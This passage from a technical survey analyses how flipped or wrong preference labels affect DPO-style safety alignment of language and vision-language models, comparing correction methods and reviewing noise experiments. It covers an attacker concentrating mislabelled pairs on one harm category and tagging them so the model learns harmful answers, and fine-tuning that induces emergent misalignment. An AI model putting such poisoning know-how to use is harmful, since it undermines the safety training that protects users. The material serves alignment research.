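With 30% noise and opinion split 60–40 on both pairs, $\delta$ is 4 percentage points, and a half-trained model is unlikely to be that accurate. With 10% noise and a 95–5 split, $\delta$ is 36 points. Loss should therefore reveal a plainly harmful answer marked "chosen" much earlier in training than a flip between two polite refusals.

### Two standard corrections

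Conservative DPO, also called label smoothing, mixes in a little of the opposite label. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit it to a 2023 note by Mitchell. Write $\mathcal{L}(a,b)$ for the DPO loss with $a$ as the chosen answer, and $\varepsilon$ for the noise rate that the developer assumes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$$

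If $M$ is now the margin in the direction of the recorded label, the weight becomes $\beta\,(\sigma(-\beta M) - \varepsilon)$. It is zero at $\beta M = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ and negative at larger margins. This gives each pair its own stopping point, which limits how firmly the model can memorise a flipped label.

But conservative DPO doesn't undo the flips. On clean data, its gradient equals the average gradient of ordinary DPO on data with a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels flipped. On data that is already noisy, it shrinks the preferences a second time.

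Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the opposite label instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Let $A$ be the loss with the true label and $B$ the loss with the label reversed. The recorded label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flipped otherwise. Averaging over these two cases gives $A$ a coefficient of $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = 1$, and the two $B$ terms cancel. So the average loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones, provided $\varepsilon$ is the true flip rate.

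However, Robust DPO makes individual errors larger, because it adds $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ to every pair's weight (in units of $\beta$), including flipped pairs. The added weight is 0.33 at 20% noise and 2 at 40%. The table compares the losses at $\beta M = 2$ with 20% noise and a correct guess of the noise rate. Its last row is a newer loss from *Unbiased Alignment*, discussed below.

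| Loss | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped copy | Average push towards the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| Robust DPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | +0.12 |
| Unbiased DPO | 0.09 | 0.23 | +0.02 |

The margin here is already above 1.39, the point where ordinary DPO stops raising it, so ordinary DPO lowers it. Robust DPO raises the margin with exactly the same net gradient as clean data would, but that gradient is the difference between two much larger opposing ones.

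Memorisation is also a worse problem for robust DPO. As the recorded margin on a single pair grows, the subtracted term grows without limit, so the loss has no lower bound and a model can keep reducing it by fitting that one label harder. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out by assuming margins are bounded.

### Guessing the noise rate

Nobody knows the noise rate of a real dataset. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat it as known in their proofs and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. The weights above show the effect of a wrong guess. If the true rate is $e$ and the guess is $\varepsilon$, ordinary DPO multiplies each preference's distance from 50% by $1-2e$. Conservative DPO multiplies the result by $1-2\varepsilon$, and robust DPO divides it by $1-2\varepsilon$.

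Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and careful annotators would split 73–27. Robust DPO recovers the 73% if the developer guesses a noise rate of 20%. A guess of 10% gives 67%, and a guess of 30% gives 85%, which overstates how much people agree. If opinion is unanimous, a guess of 30% would require a probability of 125%, so training keeps strengthening the preference without limit. Conservative DPO errs in the other direction, with higher guesses producing weaker preferences.

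*Unbiased Alignment* proposes a loss that is meant to tolerate high guesses. With $a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unb}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\beta M) + a}{\exp(\beta M) + 1}$$

A pair that the model ranks firmly against its label has almost no weight, so flipped pairs lose influence as training goes on. The loss on such a pair also can't exceed $\ln(1/a)$, or 1.61 for an assumed flip rate of 20%, which reduces the pressure to memorise it. However, a rare but correct safety label that conflicts with everything else the model has learned also loses almost all its weight, because the method can't distinguish it from a flip.

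Two years earlier, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down the same loss, apart from a constant, and set it aside as biased because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. That is correct, but the loss has its minimum in the same place as robust DPO's whenever robust DPO has one, which probably matters more.

The paper's main practical claim is that developers can safely overestimate the flip rate. Its proof assumes that the true preference is certain, so the ideal margin is infinite and an overestimate still pushes the model towards it. The claim fails when people disagree. If 65% of people prefer one refusal to another, no labels are flipped, and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the loss treats the 35% minority entirely as noise and pushes the model towards complete certainty. The same happens with any majority above 60%. In a dataset where many pairs are matters of taste, a high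 setting can therefore reduce the error from flipped labels but make the model overconfident about those pairs.

### Flip rates that differ between examples

The losses so far use one rate for every pair. *RE-PO*, which proposes a method for text models, argues that some labels are more reliable than others, for reasons including varying expertise, inconsistent instructions and adversarial feedback.

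*When Human Preferences Flip* gives each pair its own rate, $\varepsilon_x$. If $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded label, the loss is

$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big)$$

With a single rate for all pairs, this is again the *Unbiased Alignment* loss, up to a constant. With separate rates, a pair with $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$ has no weight, and above 0.5 the gradient reverses, so the model is trained toward the opposite of the labeled preference. A small logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the model, and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between this estimator and the language model.

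The paper proves that the method recovers the clean-data solution if the estimated flip rates are accurate, and that the estimator converges quickly if the language model's preferences are accurate. Each result assumes what the other is meant to establish. The underlying problem is that the method has to infer both the true preferences and the flip rate from the share of labels favouring each answer. If 70% of labels on some kind of pair favour the first answer, perhaps everyone prefers it and 30% of the labels are flipped, or perhaps no labels are flipped and opinion is divided. The method can distinguish these cases only if flips depend on the features in the regression.

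Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, similarly adapt conservative DPO to text safety data. They read the conservative loss as training towards a target probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and set a different target for each pair. Linear classifiers on the hidden states of every layer score both answers for safety, and the gap between the scores gives a confidence in the label. As printed, the formula sets $\varepsilon$ to this confidence, which would train the model to prefer the rejected answer when confidence in the label is highest. They presumably mean one minus the confidence. This method avoids guessing a global flip rate, but it relies on the model's representation of safety, which may be wrong on the same pairs as the label.

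### From training pairs to new ones

The results so far concern pairs like those in training. Two studies bound the error on new ones.

For robust DPO, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the error in the learned weights grows in proportion to $\frac{1}{1-2e}$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are flipped. Matching the quality reached with clean data therefore takes about $\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$ times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. At 20%, it would take about 83,000 noisy pairs to match 30,000 clean ones. The bound assumes that the noise rate is known and uniform, and that the starting model's answers cover the relevant features well. It is simplest for a model in which training changes only the last layer.

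Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study ordinary DPO and related losses without any correction. They bound the risk, which is the share of new pairs the model ranks wrongly. For $N$ training pairs, with high probability,

$$\text{risk} \le c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big) \quad\text{if}\quad e \le \frac12 - O\!\Big(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\Big)$$

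Here $d$ is the length of the model's hidden-state vector (4,096 in Llama models of the kind they tested), $\gamma$ measures how tightly the prompts cluster in that space, and $c$ is a constant. The noise rate appears only in the condition, not in the bound on the risk. So if the clusters are tight and well separated and the dataset is large, the model can rank almost every new pair correctly even with a lot of noise. When the clusters are looser, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $\frac{1}{\gamma^2(1-2e)^2}$. Near 50% noise, the risk rises roughly linearly to one half.

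This doesn't contradict Liang and colleagues. Im and Li measure whether the preference order is correct, and random flips weaken the preference without reversing it.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions: the prompts fall into two clusters with opposite correct answers, each answer is a single token, flips are independent, and training stops early, before the loss has changed much. The result is nearly the same for a second kind of noise, in which the flip rate is higher for close calls. The theorem explains why moderate noise can be harmless, but it gives no usable threshold for a safety dataset, because a refusal is several sentences long and harmful requests come in many more than two kinds.

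### Errors in one place

All these favourable results require correct labels to outnumber flipped ones in every group of comparisons to which the model gives a shared margin. A correct majority across the whole dataset doesn't guarantee this.

SPA-VL covers 53 kinds of harm, so each kind makes up just under 2% of the data on average. If 80% of the labels in one average-sized kind are flipped and all other labels are correct, the overall noise rate is 1.5%, about what Pan and colleagues estimated for the cleanest of their datasets. Within the affected kind, the first step has a factor of $1 - 2(0.8) = -0.6$, so training moves the model toward the harmful answer from the start. The model settles at $\beta M = -1.39$, where it prefers the harmful answer as strongly as it would prefer the refusal with 20% noise.

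Correcting for the overall flip rate doesn't help. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.015$ strengthens every preference by about 3%, including the wrong ones. *Unbiased Alignment* extends its guarantee to flip rates that vary by example, but only if the developer's setting is at least as high as the highest rate. That setting must stay below one half, so it can't cover a rate of 80%.

Im and Li remark that if each sample has its own flip rate, their theorem should apply with the average rate, because the number of flips stays limited. This reasoning works when flips are scattered across the clusters, but not when they are concentrated on one kind of request. Im and Li expect a higher risk when an adversary places the contamination, because the analysis must then allow for the worst arrangement, but they don't derive a bound for this case.

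The harm from a concentrated error also depends on whether the model can distinguish the affected requests from the rest. If it can't, correct labels on similar requests will counteract the error. An attacker therefore has reason to mark the planted pairs with something distinctive. None of these formulas predict any harm from Jian and Yang's pixel attack, where $e$ is zero.

### Where the image would enter

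These analyses all represent the image and text prompt together as a single symbol, and a flip swaps the two responses to that input. They do not cover mislabelled pairs in Wang and colleagues' image-contrast loss.

The formulas suggest one way images could make the effect of label noise worse. Take a question like those in ContraSafe-VL, where the picture determines whether the model should refuse, and suppose that every label is correct. A model that ignores the picture has the same margin for the question whatever the picture shows. If 70% of the pictures call for a refusal, the labels for the other 30% act as flips, and the model settles at $\beta M = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ in favour of refusing. At an even split it learns no preference. A loss corrected for 30% noise would drive it towards refusing every time, although the data contains no errors. The effective noise rate for a VLM therefore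 depends partly on what the model can detect in the picture. Im and Li's measure of separation could be computed from a VLM's hidden states to test this, but their own experiments use only text.

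## Experiments that add label noise on purpose

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong labels directly by corrupting a known share of the labels, training on the result and testing the model on clean data. The stated noise rate covers only these deliberate changes. If 10% of a dataset's labels were already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all pairs brings the total to 26%, because a few of the flips correct existing errors. "0% noise" means the original labels, some of which may be wrong.

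### A test on a vision-language model

Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *φ-DPO*, ran a noise test on LLaVA-1.5 (7B) in continual learning, where a model learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. The model learned to answer questions in five domains in turn, starting with remote sensing and ending with finance. In each domain, the "chosen" answer was the dataset's correct answer, and the "rejected" answer was a plausible but flawed one written by a language model. Five specialists spent about a month checking the rejected answers. The reference model was the model as it stood after the previous domain, so the preference loss also discourages forgetting.

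The loss is a modified form of DPO. If $p = \sigma(\beta M)$ is the model's probability for the recorded preference, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = -(1-p)^\gamma \log p$$

When $\gamma = 0$, this loss is ordinary DPO. When $\gamma = 2$, which worked best, the extra factor is close to zero for pairs the model already ranks confidently, so training concentrates on pairs it still gets wrong. This is meant to keep common topics from dominating training at the expense of rare ones. Truong and colleagues add this loss to ordinary supervised training on the correct answer.

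The paper's noise test added "controlled noise" to the preference data at two levels, the higher of which was 15%. The paper doesn't specify whether this meant flipping labels. It discusses ambiguous or imperfect rejected answers, so the noise may have been milder than flipped labels.

| Domain, in training order | Ordinary DPO, original data | φ-DPO, original data | φ-DPO, 15% noise | Change with noise |
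|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | 82.26% | 85.68% | 83.06% | −2.62 |
| Medical | 67.12% | 69.74% | 67.51% | −2.23 |
| Driving | 55.79% | 57.73% | 56.16% | −1.57 |
| Science | 59.58% | 61.55% | 60.40% | −1.15 |
| Finance | 93.94% | 95.28% | 94.47% | −0.81 |
| Average | 71.74% | 74.00% | 72.32% | −1.68 |

The earlier the model learned a domain, the more accuracy it lost there. Forgetting explains part of this. Average accuracy measured right after training on each domain was 0.90 points lower with noise, and extra forgetting afterwards accounted for the other 0.78 points of the drop. Finance came last, so there was no later training to make the model forget it.

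Truong and colleagues conclude that φ-DPO is robust to noise, but they tested ordinary DPO only on the original data. Ordinary DPO might also have lost only a point or two with added noise, so the table can't show how much the new loss helps. φ-DPO with 15% noise does beat ordinary DPO without added noise in every domain, by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

If the noise was flipped labels, the algebra suggests that φ-DPO should be more fragile than ordinary DPO. Differentiating the loss gives each pair a weight of

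$$\beta\,(1-p)^\gamma\big[(1-p) - \gamma\,p\log p\big]$$

The published formula has a plus sign before $\gamma$, which is presumably a misprint, because with $\gamma = 2$ it would start training in the wrong direction. At $\beta M = 2$, a correct pair has weight $0.005\beta$ and a flipped copy has weight $1.08\beta$, so one flip cancels about 220 correct labels, compared with seven under ordinary DPO. With 15% flips, the push towards the better answer stops at $\beta M = 0.65$, compared with 1.73 for ordinary DPO.

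Truong and colleagues base their argument for robustness on a proof that the imbalance between groups of pairs disappears as $\gamma$ grows. It disappears because every pair's weight goes to zero, which they acknowledge would stop the model from learning. This limiting result does not establish robustness at $\gamma = 2$.

The supervised loss may better explain the small drop. It trains the model directly on the correct answer, and noise in the preference pairs presumably doesn't affect it. Doubling the weight of the preference loss on the original data lowered average accuracy by 2.14 points, more than the noise did. So a VLM trained with both losses can keep most of its accuracy at 15% noise, but this is weak evidence about DPO used alone. The test didn't measure refusals or harmful answers.

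### Random flips in safety data

Of the noise tests below, those that measure safety use text-only models. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has 26,874 training pairs. It then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model without safety training, on the altered data for one epoch (one pass through the data).

The method, called wDPO in its first version, changes ordinary DPO in two ways. Both use the implicit margin, multiplied by $\beta$, to track during training which labels look wrong.

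The first change partly reverses suspicious labels. For each pair in a batch, the method computes the DPO loss with the recorded label and again with the label swapped. The difference between the two losses works out to exactly minus the margin, so the most suspicious pairs are simply those that the model ranks most firmly against their labels. The method picks a few of them and mixes in some of the swapped loss:

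$$\tilde\ell = (1-w)\,\ell_{\text{recorded}} + w\,\ell_{\text{swapped}}$$

This is conservative DPO with a separate $w$ for each pair. Most pairs keep $w = 0$, while the model trains on a pair with $w = 1$ as if its label were reversed. The average $w$ in a batch can't exceed 0.3, so a batch of 100 pairs can contain at most 30 full reversals.

The second change reduces the influence of the pairs with the highest losses. It finds the 70th-percentile loss in the batch and pulls any higher losses part of the way down to it. Used alone, this step helped more than the reversals did. Liu and colleagues also tried dropping the high-loss pairs altogether on Llama-3.2-3B. Attacks succeeded slightly less often, but the model scored lower on tests of knowledge and conversation and refused more harmless requests, so some of the dropped pairs were apparently useful for training.

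The reversals begin only after the first 30% of training. When Liu and colleagues allowed them from the start, CompassDPO could do worse than ordinary DPO, because early negative margins often occur while the model's preferences are still changing, not because the label is wrong. The same difficulty appears in Liang and colleagues' bound, under which loss reliably identifies flipped labels only once the model's preferences are close to their final values.

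Liu and colleagues measured attack success rate on 798 prompts from the test set using two safety classifiers, including MD-Judge. They also measured win rate, the share of test prompts on which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the dataset's chosen answer. The baselines included IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a different function of the margin, and Dr.DPO, which reduces the influence of high-loss pairs.

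| Method | ASR, no flips | ASR, 10% | ASR, 20% | ASR, 30% | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% | 44.2% | 41.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% | 45.3% | 42.7% |
| Robust DPO | 57.8% | 59.0% | 60.9% | 65.7% | 46.5% | 43.0% |
| IPO | 61.7% | 62.5% | 65.9% | 68.8% | 45.3% | 42.2% |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0% | 19.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% | 57.4% | 52.9% |
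| CompassDPO | 13.0% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 22.1% | 59.9% | 55.1% |

Before preference training, Pythia's ASR was 73.3%. Ordinary DPO lowered it by 16.2 points with the original labels and by 4.3 points with 30% flips, so about a quarter of the reduction remained. With 10% and 20% flips, 77% and 43% of the reduction remained. The formula for the first training step predicts 80%, 60% and 40% at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The measured losses are roughly the expected size, though somewhat larger. An exact match would be a coincidence, because ASR doesn't change in proportion to the margin.

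The two standard corrections, conservative DPO and robust DPO, also performed much as the algebra suggests. With 30% of the preference labels flipped, conservative DPO, which weakens preferences that noise has already weakened, kept 15% of its benefit, and robust DPO kept 49%. Dr.DPO kept 74%, and CompassDPO kept 85%, the most of any method here.

Most of CompassDPO's lead over ordinary DPO is present without added noise. The gap in ASR is 44 points with no labels flipped and 47 points with 30% flipped, while the lead in win rate shrinks from 15.7 points to 13.3. Liu and colleagues write that CompassDPO degrades more gracefully, which is true of its ASR compared with Dr.DPO's.

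Pan and colleagues estimated that only 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF were wrong, which is far too few to explain a 44-point improvement on the original labels. A likelier cause is how much one short epoch changes each model. Ordinary DPO barely changed Pythia, but with the same learning rate and no added flips, it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's ASR to 11.3%. On Llama-3-8B, also without added flips, the ASR was 26.6% for ordinary DPO, 37.9% for conservative DPO and 6.6% for robust DPO. This ordering makes sense if stronger updates help, because robust DPO raises the weight of every pair and conservative DPO lowers it. A fairer noise test would train each method until it stopped improving, or at least tune the learning rate separately for each.

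The measures have problems. Measured with the second classifier, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, the ASR of ordinary DPO was 19.2% with no flips, a third of MD-Judge's figure for the same model, and fell to 17.4% when 10% of the labels were flipped. Differences of a few points in this table are therefore weak evidence. A high win rate is also easy to achieve, because most chosen answers in the raw PKU-SafeRLHF data were unsafe, according to an audit. Pythia won 40.2% of the comparisons before any preference training.

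Liu and colleagues checked refusals of harmless requests on Llama-3.2-3B, using only the original labels. All the trained models refused many of these requests, and CompassDPO refused more than ordinary DPO but fewer than Dr.DPO. CompassDPO's low ASR may come partly from refusing too much, and the flip experiment on Pythia doesn't show whether noise makes over-refusal better or worse.

### When the flips can't reach the training signal

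Another approach tries to make the trained model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, without relabeling or reweighting the preference pairs. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) calls its version ShaPO. The reasoning is that a few bad labels can do a lot of damage if a tiny change to the model's weights can greatly raise the loss.

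ShaPO first trains a linear classifier to distinguish safe from unsafe responses using the model's internal states. It then selects the 1% of neurons whose output vectors align best with that classifier. At every fifth training step, it nudges those vectors in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low under small changes to the weights. Yang and colleagues nudge only a few neurons because they found that nudging fewer than 0.5% of all neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in loss.

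The ShaPO experiments trained Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with up to 40% of the labels flipped, and measured win rate. ShaPO-T, which applies ShaPO's nudge to a DPO-style loss, had a higher win rate than the baselines at every flip rate. ShaPO-R, which also uses an external reward model, did best at every flip rate, with a substantial lead at 40%.

ShaPO-R's result isn't really evidence of tolerance to bad labels. Its loss is

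$$-\big[t\log p + (1-t)\log(1-p)\big], \qquad t = \sigma(10\,M_{\text{ext}})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded preference, and $M_{\text{ext}}$ is the external margin. Now flip the pair. The external margin changes sign, so $t$ becomes $1-t$. At the same time $p$ becomes $1-p$, and the loss is exactly what it was before. As written, the method never uses the label, and flipping every pair in the dataset would make no difference.

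Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and credit ShaPO-R's advantage to a reward signal that is independent of the corrupted labels. But the reward model, a 7-billion-parameter network called beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, was itself trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so ShaPO-R still learns indirectly from the original labels, while the baselines learn from the flipped ones. This is a good strategy for developers who have a trustworthy reward model, but it isn't available to those whose only labels are noisy.

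The outside reward model also lowered ASR more than the nudge did in an experiment on Llama-3-8B with the original labels. Adding the reward model to DPO lowered ASR from 26.6% to 18.4%, and then adding the nudge lowered it to 16.3%.

ShaPO-T doesn't use the reward model, but its advantage also seems to come mostly from something other than the nudge. When Yang and colleagues added the nudge to ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B, ASR on the PKU-SafeRLHF test was 27.3%, slightly worse than without it. Average ASR on four other safety benchmarks fell from 28.8% to 26.3%. In the main results, however, ShaPO-T has an ASR of 2.8% with the same model and test. The main version must therefore build on a stronger loss, presumably Dr.DPO, which reaches 4.4% without any nudge. If the noise experiment used the same version, comparing ShaPO-T with ordinary DPO mostly measures the effect of Dr.DPO.

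The two studies also report different results for Dr.DPO. Their teams overlap, they report the same main settings, and their figures for ordinary, conservative and robust DPO on Pythia's original labels are identical. But Liu and colleagues report an ASR of 17.0% for Dr.DPO, while Yang and colleagues report 30.0%. This 13-point difference is larger than the 10-point gap between CompassDPO and Dr.DPO when 30% of labels are flipped. CompassDPO may well be better, but establishing that would take repeated training runs.

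### When the flips follow a rule

Randomly flipped labels contradict one another as well as the correct labels, so a method can treat disagreement with the model as a sign of error. *Learning Where It Matters* tests flips that agree with one another. It trains Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with random flips, then with its length-dependent flips, which favour shorter answers. It measures reward accuracy on a test set, not safety.

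Dr.DPO tolerates random label flips. When length-dependent flips reach a rate of 20% or more, it performs worse than ordinary DPO, which has no mechanism for handling noise.

A probable reason is that the flipped labels can teach the model a simple but wrong rule. Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in half of the pairs, and someone flips 20% of all pairs, taking them only from that half. The shorter answer now wins in 70% of the pairs, so a model can quickly learn "shorter is better". The flipped pairs then have low losses, and the high losses belong to correctly labelled pairs in which the longer answer won. A method that reduces the influence of high-loss pairs would give less weight to the pairs that could correct the rule.

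CompassDPO should be vulnerable to the same failure, since it also limits high-loss pairs and may reverse the labels that conflict most with the model. Liu and colleagues flipped labels only at random, so they didn't test this.

Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), the method in *Learning Where It Matters*, uses a different warning sign, a sharp fall in a pair's margin when the model's weights change slightly. GAPO's margin is the difference in average log-probability per token between the two responses, with no reference model. For each batch, GAPO makes a temporary copy of the model and moves the copy's weights a small step in the direction that shrinks the batch's average margin fastest. Pairs whose margins fall sharply in the copy get less weight in the update, while pairs with stable margins keep most of theirs. Each training step takes about twice as long as in SimPO, a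 comparable method that also has no reference model.

GAPO had the highest accuracy under both kinds of flips and degraded smoothly with the length-dependent ones. But it doesn't detect flips well. With 20% random flips, the flipped pairs had 17% less weight than the clean pairs on average by the end of the first epoch, which is equivalent to lowering the noise rate from 20% to about 17%. Only 30% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped.

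A second experiment trained a larger text model, Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback with 20% of the preference labels flipped at random. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following that adjusts for answer length, the win rate fell from 32.1% to 25.1% for SimPO and from 35.7% to 27.8% for GAPO. GAPO still scored higher, but its win rate fell slightly more than SimPO's. Dr.DPO scored 27.4% with the same flips. GAPO's score varied by about 0.7 points between training runs on the original labels, so its 0.4-point lead over Dr.DPO could be chance.

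A length rule could be especially misleading in safety data. Refusals are often short, so flips that favour short answers might lower ASR while making the model curt or unhelpful. A researcher who looked only at ASR could conclude that the noise helped. Flips that favour long answers would raise ASR whenever the harmful answer is the more detailed one.

### An apparent contradiction from 2024

Two earlier studies on text models seem to disagree about whether noise matters. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found that small increases in the noise rate could cause large losses in win rate. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, called preference datasets extremely noise invariant.

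Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four preference datasets, using four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best reward accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the range was 84.9% to 94.4%.

These percentages understate the damage to the reward models, because guessing is right half the time. If a reward model that scores 70% when trained on the original labels keeps 78.9% of that score, it scores 55%, losing about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 95.4%, the top of the range, it scores 67%, which is a small loss.

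The accuracy losses on PKU-SafeRLHF are close to what sample-size theory suggests. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' formula implies that with 30% noise, you need about 6.3 times as many pairs to do equally well, or 2.6 doublings of the data. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of PKU-SafeRLHF improved accuracy by 2.4–4.7%, so losing 2.6 doublings should reduce accuracy by roughly 6–12%. The actual losses were 6–15%. This is only a rough check because the formula was derived for a different training method.

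Shen and colleagues also found that flipping more labels moved the reward models' preference probabilities towards 50%. The better answer usually still received the higher probability, but by a smaller margin, which doesn't affect accuracy. On UltraFeedback, the original reward model had been overconfident, so this shift brought its probabilities closer to the actual frequencies. With 30% of labels flipped, the average gap between the two fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

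Most of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. A reward model only has to rank the two answers correctly, while a model that writes answers has to overcome any preference its reference model had for the worse one. In the birthday-card example with 40% noise, DPO stops before the refusal becomes more likely than the harmful answer, yet reward accuracy counts the pair as a success. If many pairs are near this threshold, a slightly smaller margin can change many answers at once.

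ASR is sometimes more sensitive to label noise than win rate. With 30% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO on Pythia lost only 2.4 points of win rate, while its ASR rose by 12 points. Training had raised Pythia's win rate by only 4 points, so there was little improvement to lose. A claim that a method loses only a few points to noise should therefore include the score before training.

### What carries over to images

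Random label flips generally weaken the learned preference but leave it in the right direction. The same should hold for VLMs, because they train with the same loss. The φ-DPO results are consistent with this, although they involve a second loss and the kind of noise is unclear.

The size of the effect on LLaVA can't be calculated from the text results. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, DPO on SPA-VL lowered LLaVA's average ASR from 20.5% to 0.6%. If LLaVA kept only a quarter of that benefit with 30% of the labels flipped, as Pythia did, its ASR would be about 15%. But Pythia had no safety training, and a single epoch of DPO barely improved it. LLaVA started out safer and learned to refuse almost every test request, so its margins may be large enough to shrink considerably before many answers change. Its ASR would therefore probably be below 15%.

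The warning from the length experiment applies more directly. When a judge reads only the text, it makes the same mistake on every pair where the harm is in the picture. These errors are consistent, like the length-dependent flips, and a VLM that also neglects the picture will fit them easily. The correct labels on such pairs would then have the highest losses. Dr.DPO and CompassDPO would reduce the influence of these correct labels, and CompassDPO might reverse some of them. GAPO's check could do better, but its tests used no images.

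CompassDPO uses only quantities that ordinary DPO already computes, so it would be straightforward to apply to a VLM. ShaPO-R would need a reward model that can judge safety from an image. If that model did little better than guessing, as Llama-3.2-90B-Vision did on Multimodal RewardBench's safety items, it would introduce more label noise than the 40% that Yang and colleagues added.

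## What harmful or mislabelled examples do in supervised fine-tuning

Much of the evidence on bad training data in VLMs comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which each example has one target answer and the model learns to reproduce it. There is no rejected answer and no reference model. With $y^*$ as the target, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid m,q)\big]$$

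A bad example in a supervised fine-tuning dataset has a bad target response, either compliance where the model should refuse or a refusal where it should help. These datasets have no preference labels to flip.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO also respond differently to the same share of bad examples. Suppose 10% of the targets for insulting birthday-card requests are harmful answers, the rest are refusals, and the model can't tell the requests apart. The supervised loss is lowest when the model's answers match those proportions, so the model ends up giving the harmful answer about one time in ten. Ordinary DPO with 10% of its labels flipped and $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds in favour of the refusal by about 3.5 billion by its stopping point, because a small $\beta$ magnifies the majority preference.

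Supervised results are therefore only indirect evidence about preference data. They probably overstate the harm from scattered label flips, but may understate it when most labels for one kind of request are wrong, since DPO would then magnify the preference for the harmful answer.

### Prejudiced answers about faces

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small Google VLM, on 1,500 examples. Each example pairs a photograph of a face with a question that invites a stereotype, such as whether a boy is already involved in street crime, and a target answer that supplies the stereotype. They trained it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices determines how many parameters training can adjust.

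The tests used 250 ordinary questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only prompts, none of them about race. Another model, GLM-4.6V, scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100, and Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three answers to each question. On the image questions, the original model averaged 1.4. After training, the average was 39.1 at rank 8, 70.7 at rank 128, and 71.4 at rank 256. Researchers call this spread to unrelated subjects emergent misalignment. Earlier work had found it in text models that were trained to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on other subjects.

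The scores probably exaggerate how harmful the model became. When the model described an imaginary skydiving scene instead of the image it was given, the judge scored the answer 95. The judge's instructions count misdescribing an image as misalignment and require the higher score when in doubt, so the average mixes harmful answers with ordinary errors. Averaging the scores of the three answers instead of keeping the worst lowers the rank-128 score from 70.7 to 55.2, which is still very high.

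Gulati and Raval compare their models only with the untouched original. The face dataset has a safe answer for every question, so they could also have compared them with a model fine-tuned on the safe answers alone. That control would help because some of the damage may come from training hard on one narrow kind of picture, whatever the answers.

On text-only prompts the scores were much lower, at 1.2 for rank 8 and 41.2 for rank 128. Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests can badly underestimate the damage to a VLM. This is a useful warning, since a developer who tested the rank-8 model only on text would have missed the damage. But the results don't show that images are inherently more dangerous, because every training example included an image, which made the image test more similar to the training. The two tests also asked different questions.

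The study's most quoted result will probably be that 10% harmful data is enough to cause misalignment. With 10% harmful examples and 90% benign ones, the misalignment score was 39.12 ± 1.51. But the rank-8 model trained entirely on harmful data has the same score and error margin to two decimal places. The paper doesn't explain the match, which may be a coincidence but seems more likely to be a copying mistake. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 10% figure shouldn't carry much weight.

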